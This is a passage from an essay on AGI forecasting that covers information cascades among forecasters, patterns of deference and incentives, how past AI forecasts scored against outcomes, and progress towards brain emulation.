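Bayesian Investor's other main objection is that "subfield" can mean two things. If it means a kind of task, such as recognising images or understanding language, then AGI requires all of them, and the median is a reasonable guide or even too optimistic. If it means a method, one good method can make the others obsolete. Genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, were once fashionable but looked outdated next to neural networks by 2016. An expert can accurately report slow progress in a method that is about to be abandoned, but that report doesn't help predict when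 AGI will arrive. Hanson used both meanings and got similar results, which Bayesian Investor accepted as some support for the median.

Later progress has supported the objection. Neural networks became the main method in image recognition, translation and most other subfields, including many that had their own specialised methods in 2012. At Hanson's constant pace, AI would have covered only a further 3.5 to 7 percent of the distance to human level in the 14 years to 2026. But Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. Progress in physical skills may have been much slower, and most definitions of AGI require more than mathematics. Still, the assumption of a constant pace was badly wrong for a large part of mental work, and it underestimated progress, which is the error that exponential growth bias would produce.

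## Copying, deference and incentives

Forecasters also listen to one another, and copying can make a poorly supported date look like a consensus. Many have something to gain from the date they name, which can change the date they give in public and perhaps the one they believe.

### Ten voices with the evidence of two

In an information cascade, people copy earlier opinions, so many people's opinions rest on the evidence of a few. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch modelled the process in 1992, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it. In the model, sensible, honest people speak in turn, and each hears the earlier speakers' conclusions but not their evidence.

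Suppose that AGI will arrive in either 2035 or 2060, and that the two dates are equally likely at the start. Each person has private evidence that points to the right date two times in three. Ruth speaks first. Her evidence points to 2035, so she says 2035. Hugo's evidence agrees, and he says the same. Vera's evidence points to 2060. Each piece of evidence doubles the odds on the date it favours, so Vera's odds on 2035 are:

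*2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1*

Vera's best guess is 2035, even though her own evidence points to a different date. The fourth person then hears three people name 2035, but Vera would have named it whatever her evidence was, so her answer adds no information. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as Vera and copies too, as does everyone afterwards.

Ruth and Hugo will both be wrong one time in nine (⅓ × ⅓) and both right four times in nine. The rest of the time they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the third person starts afresh. When they agree, the odds are therefore 4 to 1 that they are right. An outsider who hears ten people say 2035 and assumes that each judged independently will calculate odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, but the correct odds are still 4 to 1. A cascade of a hundred people would also be wrong one time in five, whereas a hundred people who pooled their private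 evidence would almost always find the right date.

This version assumes that people go with their own evidence when the odds are even. In the original model they toss a coin, which makes Hugo's agreement less informative. If *p* is the chance that one person's evidence is right, the chance that the cascade is right is:

*p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)] = 5/7 ≈ 71% when p = 2/3*

Someone who ignored everybody else would be right 67% of the time.

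The date a cascade settles on depends heavily on who speaks first. If the first four pieces of evidence point to 2035, 2035, 2060 and 2060, everyone ends up saying 2035, but if the order is reversed, everyone says 2060. A cascade therefore has no built-in tendency towards early or late dates. It would spread early ones if optimists tended to speak first, which is plausible if they are keener to publish.

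The problem is worse when the first speaker is respected. If Ruth's evidence is known to be even slightly better than everyone else's, Hugo will copy her immediately, and the whole group's opinion will rest on her evidence alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits this kind of influence.

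Cascades also break easily. One new piece of public evidence for 2060 would cut the odds on 2035 from 4:1 to 2:1. The next person whose private evidence favoured 2060 would then be at even odds, and could say so. A community in a cascade might therefore change its dates abruptly after fairly minor news. Forecast AGI dates did change abruptly after the release of ChatGPT, but that was major news and would have changed independent thinkers' forecasts too.

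People do copy one another outside the model. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade copied other people's mistaken choices instead of following their own evidence.

### When people can name any date

Real forecasters can choose from more than two dates, which makes a strict cascade much less likely. When answers can vary continuously, even weak private evidence usually shifts a person's answer a little, and later listeners can learn from the shift. Suppose Ruth and Hugo each say 2035, and Vera's own evidence suggests 2060. If she weights all three dates equally, she will say 2043. Anyone who knows how she reached that date can work out that her own evidence pointed to 2060.

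Listeners often don't know how much one forecast draws on others. Leo has no evidence of his own, so he averages the three dates he has heard and gets 2038. That is five years earlier than the evidence suggests, because he counted Ruth's and Hugo's evidence twice, once in their own dates and again in Vera's. If Ruth and Hugo had started with a late date, his average would have been too late.

Shared reading can do similar damage even if nobody copies anyone's date. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, and all the forecasts are equally noisy, the average of *n* forecasts is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

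*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

If forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten forecasts are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 3.3. Nobody can measure this correlation for AGI forecasts yet, because their errors are still unknown. But people who read the same reports, share friends and work for the same few employers probably make many of the same errors.

Convergence Analysis' 2024 review, *Timelines to Transformative AI*, found that most of the recent median forecasts placed transformative AI 10 to 40 years away. It advised caution about this agreement, partly because of information cascades. The review also compared two detailed models, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one by the research group Epoch. Their medians were only about 20 years apart, although they estimated the computing power needed in very different ways. Neither model was copied from the other, but both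 depend on the assumption that more computing power will keep producing more capable AI, so both dates are wrong if that assumption is wrong.

### Who defers to whom

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people are treating one another's dates as independent when all their knowledge may come from the same ten or so people. This would make them too confident, and groups of friends could converge on a date for no good reason. The post asks people to say whose judgement they are relying on, rather than just giving a forecast such as "median 2040".

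*Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents themselves, each at least twice as common as any other. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well-known writers on AI risk. The organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so respondents who deferred to all three may not have been relying on three independent opinions.

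The number of people who named themselves suggests more independent thought than was feared in the original post. But the sample was self-selected, and respondents had to decide how much thinking counts as having their own view. One reader suggested that the survey measured whom people *claim* to defer to, since admitting to having no independent view is uncomfortable. Another suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to those named more often.

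When a widely followed forecaster changes their mind, many other people may change their dates too. In 2022 Cotra put even odds on transformative AI by 2040, which Convergence Analysis describes as significantly earlier than Cotra's 2020 view. If 30 followers had adjusted their own dates to match, an observer would have seen 31 people move to earlier dates, although only one had examined the evidence.

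People may also defer without noticing. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* pointed out that someone who hears technical reasons for an early date may think they are weighing the reasons when they are mostly trusting the speaker. The speaker may have left out the counterarguments.

Another commenter recalled asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they thought AI was about to reach a particular capability. They answered that smart people they trusted had told them so. The commenter questioned a couple of them further and traced their belief to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis proved right about a year later, so copying had spread a correct forecast, as it usually does in the model. But the number of believers was a poor measure of how strong the evidence was.

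The opposite habit, which a third commenter called "anti-deference", can also distort dates. The commenter's example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current methods can produce AGI. People who distrust Marcus might treat his doubts as a reason to expect AGI sooner, which makes sense only if he is wrong more often than chance.

Some forecasters try to limit copying. A commenter on the essay *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) gave about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The commenter usually states probabilities close to their independent view "to avoid deference cascades". Taking other people's opinions into account would make the forecast's median somewhat later and its spread wider. Reporting independent views preserves the private evidence that people in a cascade hide, but it can mislead anyone who assumes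 the published numbers are the forecaster's final opinion.

Published forecasts can have contributors in common, which is easy to miss. 80,000 Hours treats Samotsvety's 2023 forecast as one of its five expert views, and notes that Eli Lifland, one of the team's leaders, also worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Lifland is also the first-named author of the 2026 update that gives a substantial chance of AGI before 2028. The three forecasts are therefore not independent, though they aren't copies of one another, because he worked with different colleagues on these projects.

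### Guessing what colleagues expect

Forecasters can defer to their colleagues only if they know what those colleagues think. In their 2025 survey of 67 experts, Caviola and Saad tested this knowledge by asking the experts to guess their group's median answer to one question, the probability that digital minds will exist by 2040. Accurate guesses could earn them more money.

| Group | People | Average guess | Actual median |
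|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts thought their colleagues were much more sceptical than they were. No other group's error was statistically significant, although the two smallest groups were too small to test properly. Caviola and Saad suggest that professional pressure may stop people from voicing early dates, which would make such views seem rarer than they are. They also suggest that the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds early. In that case, the AI experts may have judged their field correctly and misjudged only who had answered the survey.

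The philosophers' and scientists' accurate guesses about their peers may have been luck. Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 34%, while the actual medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%. If nearly everyone guesses about a third, the guesses will be accurate for any group whose median is about a third.

A much larger survey found errors in the opposite direction. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when AI will have subjective experience. When guessing others' forecasts, both groups tended to give earlier dates than the actual medians. But both were accurate about their own group when the question supplied a probability and asked for a year. So people's impressions of their peers' forecasts may depend on the wording of the question, as their own forecasts do.

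Misjudging colleagues' views could influence later forecasts. Suppose every AI expert privately gives a 50% chance, believes the others give 32%, and moves halfway towards them. They will all say 41%, and each will take the others' answers as a sign that the field is fairly sceptical. The errors in the larger survey would instead push people towards earlier dates. Both sets of guesses were about computers with subjective experience, not AGI dates, and together they give no reason to expect this effect to favour early or late dates overall.

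### Incentives in both directions

Arguments about motives usually give each group one incentive. Most groups have reasons to lean either way:

| Group | Reasons to name an early date | Reasons to name a late date |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Investment, recruits | Less pressure for regulation, no missed deadline |
| Academics | Grants and students for an exciting field | Fear of ridicule, memories of funding cuts |
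| Campaigners on AI risk | Attention to an urgent problem | Loss of trust if the date passes quietly |
| Sceptics | Fear of looking foolish if AI advances quickly | An audience that is tired of hype |

These are plausible motives, and the table doesn't show that any of them has changed a forecast. Evidence of influence is much scarcer.

Critics of company leaders' AGI forecasts usually point to the leaders' position. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that it is their job to overhype, and compares them to tobacco executives talking about safety. 80,000 Hours agrees that leaders want to promote their work and raise money, but adds that they have the best view of the next generation of AI systems. Tobacco executives may also know more than the public, so the comparison still gives outsiders a reason to check what leaders say, but it doesn't show how many years to add to their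 dates.

According to Lawfare, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in a book-length manuscript released in June 2024 that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. He was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on that idea. Lawfare concluded that the incentives called for intense scrutiny. But someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would have a good reason to start such a fund, so the fund doesn't show that money influenced the date. Better evidence of influence would be a forecast that moved earlier just as the fundraising began, without a new technical argument.

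Funding for AI fell sharply in the 1970s and again around the end of the 1980s, after the field had failed to meet expectations. Academics who lived through one of these "AI winters" may think it safer to give a distant date, or none. Caviola and Saad suggest professional pressure as one possible explanation for the AI experts' guesses, and it would have a similar effect.

Campaigners can emphasise early dates without misstating their beliefs. Ord observes that both AI enthusiasts and people worried about existential risk talk a lot about the next few years, because a transformation that soon would matter enormously even if it is unlikely. More cautious people emphasise the later dates they consider more probable. Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038, with about a 20% chance in the next five years. Someone with that forecast could truthfully give a minister very different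 impressions by saying either that such AI might arrive within five years or that it will probably take more than ten.

In the comments on Ord's essay, an *AI 2027* co-author explained why the scenario used that year. Kokotajlo, who led the project, had a median of 2027 when the team began writing and later moved it to 2028. By this account, the team kept 2027 mainly because changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work, though the other authors also thought 2027 plausible enough. The co-author also gave some weight to warning people that dramatic change could come very soon, but said that the scenario's chances of spreading were not an explicit consideration. This insider's account may be biased in the authors' favor, but a critic who looked only for a motive would probably have missed the effort of rewriting as an explanation.

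The choice may still backfire. Ord expects some people to dismiss the wider community if 2027 passes without incident, because many news outlets reported the scenario as a precise prediction. That gives campaigners a reason to prefer later dates next time.

Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Good Judgment, a company built around human superforecasters, has an obvious interest in how soon AI will outperform them. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to a 2026 summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which said that AI is expected to surpass top human forecasters within a few years. Good Judgment says that the full report's findings are very different. Anyone can check that complaint by comparing the summary with the report, whatever the company's motives.

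### How forecasters used one leader's statement

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, asks its members to explain their forecasts in writing, which gives a rare view of how they use statements by company leaders. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. One question asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The experts' estimates were about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, the most optimistic quarter gave at least 50% and the least optimistic quarter 10% or less.

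Panelists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. These panelists treated the statement as strong, concrete evidence. Those with low forecasts generally didn't mention it, or dismissed what companies say about themselves. One expert instead cited a June 2025 statement by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them.

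LEAP's analysis links citing Hassabis to giving a high forecast, but does not show which came first. His statement may have raised some forecasts. Other panelists may already have expected fast progress and cited him because he agreed with them. Either way, forecasts that relied on his statement would share any error in it, so a large number of high forecasts would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

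The two sides also disagreed about matters unrelated to trust in a company. Optimists tended to interpret "substantially assist" more broadly than sceptics did. Many sceptics pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. They thought this made success by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. The optimists mostly ignored the historical record or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.

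Hassabis's statement turned out to be useful evidence about timing, and panelists who ignored it because of his position discarded real information. He meant a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In September 2026, 20 months after he spoke, OpenAI announced that a group of its AI agents had solved it (Smithsonian Magazine, *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*). His prediction was only a few months too early, though the announcement came from a rival company.

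*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that most of its experts rejected the company leaders' early dates. Panelists who agree don't seem to be simply copying one another either, since people who had only copied a forecast would be more likely to repeat the reasons that came with it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a later round, even forecasters who agreed on the direction of AI's effects gave very different reasons. Some saw high company valuations and the rush to build data centres as signs of a bubble, while others expected better AI agents to increase revenue dramatically.

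## What forecasts that have come due show

Nobody can score today's AGI forecasts yet, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI have come due since 2022. AI did better on tests and mathematics than most groups expected, and superforecasters and the public were usually further off than experts. Some forecasts overestimated AI's wider effects and others underestimated them.

### A tournament held just before ChatGPT

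In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people about threats to humanity such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on those subjects. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

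According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), everyone first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on four AI results that then happened:

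| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Events with a 9% chance happen about one time in 11, so no single row proves an error. Four surprises together look much worse. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would be the product of the separate chances:

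*superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 1 in 32,000*

*experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 1 in 500*

The four results were not independent, because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all of them. In the extreme case, AI would reach the other three scores whenever it won olympiad gold. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of gold, which the superforecasters put at about 1 in 43 and the experts at about 1 in 12. Both groups still look too cautious, but the experts' advantage is less than 4 to 1 instead of about 65 to 1.

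Both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. The median superforecaster predicted a 2024 price of $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

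In both fields, experts expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. People who expect progress in a field may be more likely to enter it, which would fit this pattern. The experts' better record on AI may therefore be partly due to optimism that happened to be right for this period.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than the mechanical rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant, but still did not beat extending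 the trend.

### Misses by a panel that had seen ChatGPT

The institute's standing panel, LEAP, began work in 2025, when everyone had seen what language models could do. It pays experts about $167 for each survey, with extra prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three. AI still overtook, or nearly reached, several of their median forecasts long before the dates in question:

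| Test | When experts answered | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 31% by end of 2025 | 41% |
| FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 55% by end of 2027, 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| METR time horizon | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

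FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that superforecasters gave answers similar to the experts', while the public expected only 38% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2030.

Panelists also named a score that they thought AI had a one-in-four chance of exceeding. For the end of 2025, the median expert named 41.3%. Epoch AI gives the outcome as 40.7%, so the first miss was within the range that experts thought likely. For the end of 2030, the median expert named 93%, but Todd puts the best score in September 2026 at 94%, which means AI passed that level more than four years early.

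The coding miss is harder to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which matched the 2030 forecast about five years early. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a score of 14% would mean about two. Even if nothing but the choice of problems varied, a score of 33% would have a standard error of 12 percentage points:

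*√(0.33 × 0.67 / 15) ≈ 0.12*

Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025, so the direction of the error seems reliable even if its size does not.

The time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, before the survey closed, METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. Todd had forecast six hours, and wrote in October that this seemed on track.

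### Open problems in mathematics

The largest miss was about famous unsolved problems. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

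LEAP's experts did only slightly better. In the summer of 2025 they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027. Their figures were 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, and a straight line between those reaches 50% in about 2037. Some had the prize's two-year waiting period in mind, which would justify a low figure for 2027 but not a 50% date a decade later.

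Todd himself gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many LEAP panelists thought the same. One mathematician said gifted students can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while Millennium problems can take a whole career.

This was a reasoned theory about what AI lacked, and it turned out to be wrong. Exponential growth bias would push forecasts in the same direction, but no psychological bias is needed to explain the error. A forecaster with perfect intuition about growth would have made the same error if they believed that progress on tests would not lead to original mathematics.

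### Company leaders and an aggressive scenario

Todd found that company leaders' forecasts were slightly too early and other groups' were too late. His rule of thumb was that "in six months" meant six to 18 months, or one to three times the leader's stated wait. The students in the thesis study took 1.64 times as long as they predicted, which falls within that range.

Applying the same multiples to a leader's forecast of AGI in three years would give three to nine years. But Todd's rule describes short-range claims, and someone who is reliable about the next product could still be badly wrong about AGI. The leaders' dates for human-level AI mostly run from 2026 to 2029 and have barely begun to come due.

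Public claims are also hard to score, because they are often vague and the scorer has to choose which ones count. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of notable public predictions, reports a less flattering result than Todd's, since most of the predictions it collected about 2025 overestimated AI. Its compiler warns of a selection effect like the publication filter described earlier. That effect would explain why the forecasts people hear are too bold even though typical forecasters can be too cautious.

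The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extremely fast, has also held up fairly well. According to Todd, events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as it described. At that pace, a development it placed two years ahead would take 2.2 to 2.9 years. *AI 2027* described the course of events its writers thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast, so a somewhat slower pace is not a serious miss.

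AI company revenue grew faster than even the *AI 2027* scenario projected. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July.

Todd has a stake in his comparison, which vindicates him after critics accused his March 2025 article on AGI by 2030 of repeating company hype. But he does report his own errors, and in most of them he underestimated progress. He also thinks his median forecast of $225 billion in total revenue at the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

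### Forecasters who were close

Not every group missed AI's progress on tests. The AI Digest, a website about AI, asked readers around the start of 2025 to forecast the year ahead, and 421 answered. Most had found the survey through its newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
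|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

(A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a solution by human experts.)

These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, while LEAP's experts, who answered about half a year later, were ten points too low. The difference could come from the enthusiasm of the AI Digest's readers or from the best scores each group was given as a starting point. LEAP told its panelists that the best score so far was 19%. The AI Digest's survey first gave 2%, but OpenAI announced 24% while the survey was open, and the organisers later updated their reference figures.

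The Cybench miss had a more specific cause. Some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts were about the companies' behaviour as much as the models' ability.

Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster many Effective Altruism Forum users said they relied on, came third in the AI Digest's survey. She scored her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her largest error was on the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which she expected to reach about $17 billion. It reached about $30 billion.

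The median forecast for revenue, $16 billion, was also far too low. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still far too low. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

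Forecasters in an earlier tournament on Metaculus also erred in both directions. Open Philanthropy commissioned its 111 questions in 2019, and forecasters competed for prize money. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Taking all the questions together, Prieto found no evidence of bias.

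The overestimates may have little to do with AI progress. Some of the computing questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. The underestimates are more informative. Most of these questions came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after, so forecasters were too cautious about benchmarks before the recent boom as well as during it.

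### The same milestones in 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts' early surveys asked researchers when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the answers, partly by subjective judgement. The 2016 forecasts looked very good, with dates that were too early for six milestones, too late for six, and exactly right for the history essay.

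The 2022 researchers answered the same questions and did far worse. Nine milestones had happened by 2023, all before the researchers' median dates, but any milestone reached by then would have been early because the earliest median date was 2024. The stronger evidence against their forecasts is that they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

Some of the nine milestones had already been reached before the survey. A program beat leading poker players in 2019, yet the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

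Alexander suspects that researchers say "five years" or "ten years" because those waits sound right for a problem of a certain difficulty, whatever the year. In the six years between 2016 and 2022, the median predicted milestone date moved three years later, halfway between staying fixed and staying the same number of years away. If he is right, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky, because AI happened to solve the moderately difficult problems after about the wait that researchers usually predict for them.

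### Work and output

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd reports that they were right. LEAP's experts did not expect mass unemployment later in the decade either. Their median forecast was that American white-collar jobs would grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the previous trend continued. A quarter of them expected a fall of more than 4%.

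A forecaster can be right about jobs and wrong about mathematics, because economic effects lag behind abilities. Someone who defines AGI by its economic effects could reasonably give the benchmark results less weight than someone who defines it by ability.

### From test scores to AGI dates

Developers try to raise benchmark scores, which makes those scores a poor sample of what AGI would need to do. Epoch AI notes that some people are employed to improve their company's score on SWE-bench Verified. It also describes the tasks in RE-Bench as much tidier than real research, with quick feedback and little going on at once. A forecaster might underestimate benchmark scores and still predict AGI too early if the abilities that benchmarks don't test improve more slowly.

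People can also agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise and disagree about what the scores mean for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. A crucial disagreement between them is over how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, so higher scores than expected would not settle it. The mathematics and the revenue are harder to dismiss, because an open problem has no known answer for a model to memorise and customers do not pay for test results.

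Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks in the Metaculus tournament, the 2022 tournament and LEAP, but these misses are not all independent, because all three fell within the same long period of rapid growth in the computing power used for AI. If that growth slowed sharply, forecasters who had learned to expect fast progress could start to overestimate it.

Even a well-measured error does not fix the correction to an AGI date. In mid-2025 the median LEAP expert expected a 75% score on FrontierMath in about five and a half years, and AI passed it in less than one and a quarter. One reading is that experts underestimated the speed of progress by a factor of about 4.5. Another is that they were roughly four years late, and would be for any target. Applied to their median date for AGI of 2050, these give very different answers:

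*wrong speed: 2026 + 24 / 4.5 ≈ 2031*

*fixed delay: 2050 − 4 = 2046*

Both could be wrong, because the experts gave the 2050 date in spring 2026, after several of the misses, and may already have allowed for them. They seem to have learned something. LEAP asked panelists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among the 264 panelists who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

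Short-range accuracy also doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on risks over the rest of the century. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. The 2022 tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030, when a question comes due on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

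## Brain emulation dates

Forecasters of brain emulation have even less of a record to learn from than forecasters of AGI. Published estimates for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to about 2125. However, people broadly agree on the work emulation requires, which makes it possible to check an estimate stage by stage.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

To emulate a brain, researchers must record the activity of neurons in a living brain, map how the neurons connect, and build a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal workings. They make the map by cutting dead brain tissue into very thin slices, imaging the slices under a microscope and reassembling the images by computer. They need the recordings to set the values in the model's equations, such as how strongly one neuron excites another.

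Zanichelli and colleagues assessed progress up to 2025, and their project lead, Max Schons, added some details in his essay for Asimov Press:

| Animal | Neurons | Recording | Map | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half the neurons, for minutes | Complete, about ten datasets | Basic behaviours in a virtual body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | About 80% of the brain | Expected in 2026 | Basic model of the whole brain |
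| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Part of the brain | Complete for a male and a female | Feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | Up to 1 million neurons | 1 mm³, about 120,000 neurons | Parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Up to about 1,000 neurons per implant | 1 mm³ | Crude simulation at full scale |

Nobody has recorded the activity of a whole brain in any animal. The smallest animal isn't the easiest to record, because researchers have recorded less than a third of the neurons in a freely moving worm, which twists and swings its head too much as it crawls.

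Work on the fruit fly has since moved quickly. In September 2026 Janelia, an American research campus, released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, made with Google's help. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* in Tom's Hardware. It includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body, so modellers can use it to move a virtual fly.

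Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The map of the fly brain also lacks much of the information a model needs, including the strength and speed of connections and the electrical properties of neurons. It gives only the number of connections between two neurons. A 2024 model of the fly brain used the same settings for every neuron and scaled all the connections by one constant, found by trial and error, but still produced simple behaviours.

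In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a replica of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the replica can't form memories. Whether such a model counts as an emulation depends on the definition. The minimum set by Zanichelli and colleagues doesn't mention learning, but Schons's own list of essential parts includes changes in wiring caused by activity. People using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether a virtual fly in 2031 fulfilled a forecast, even if they agreed about everything it did.

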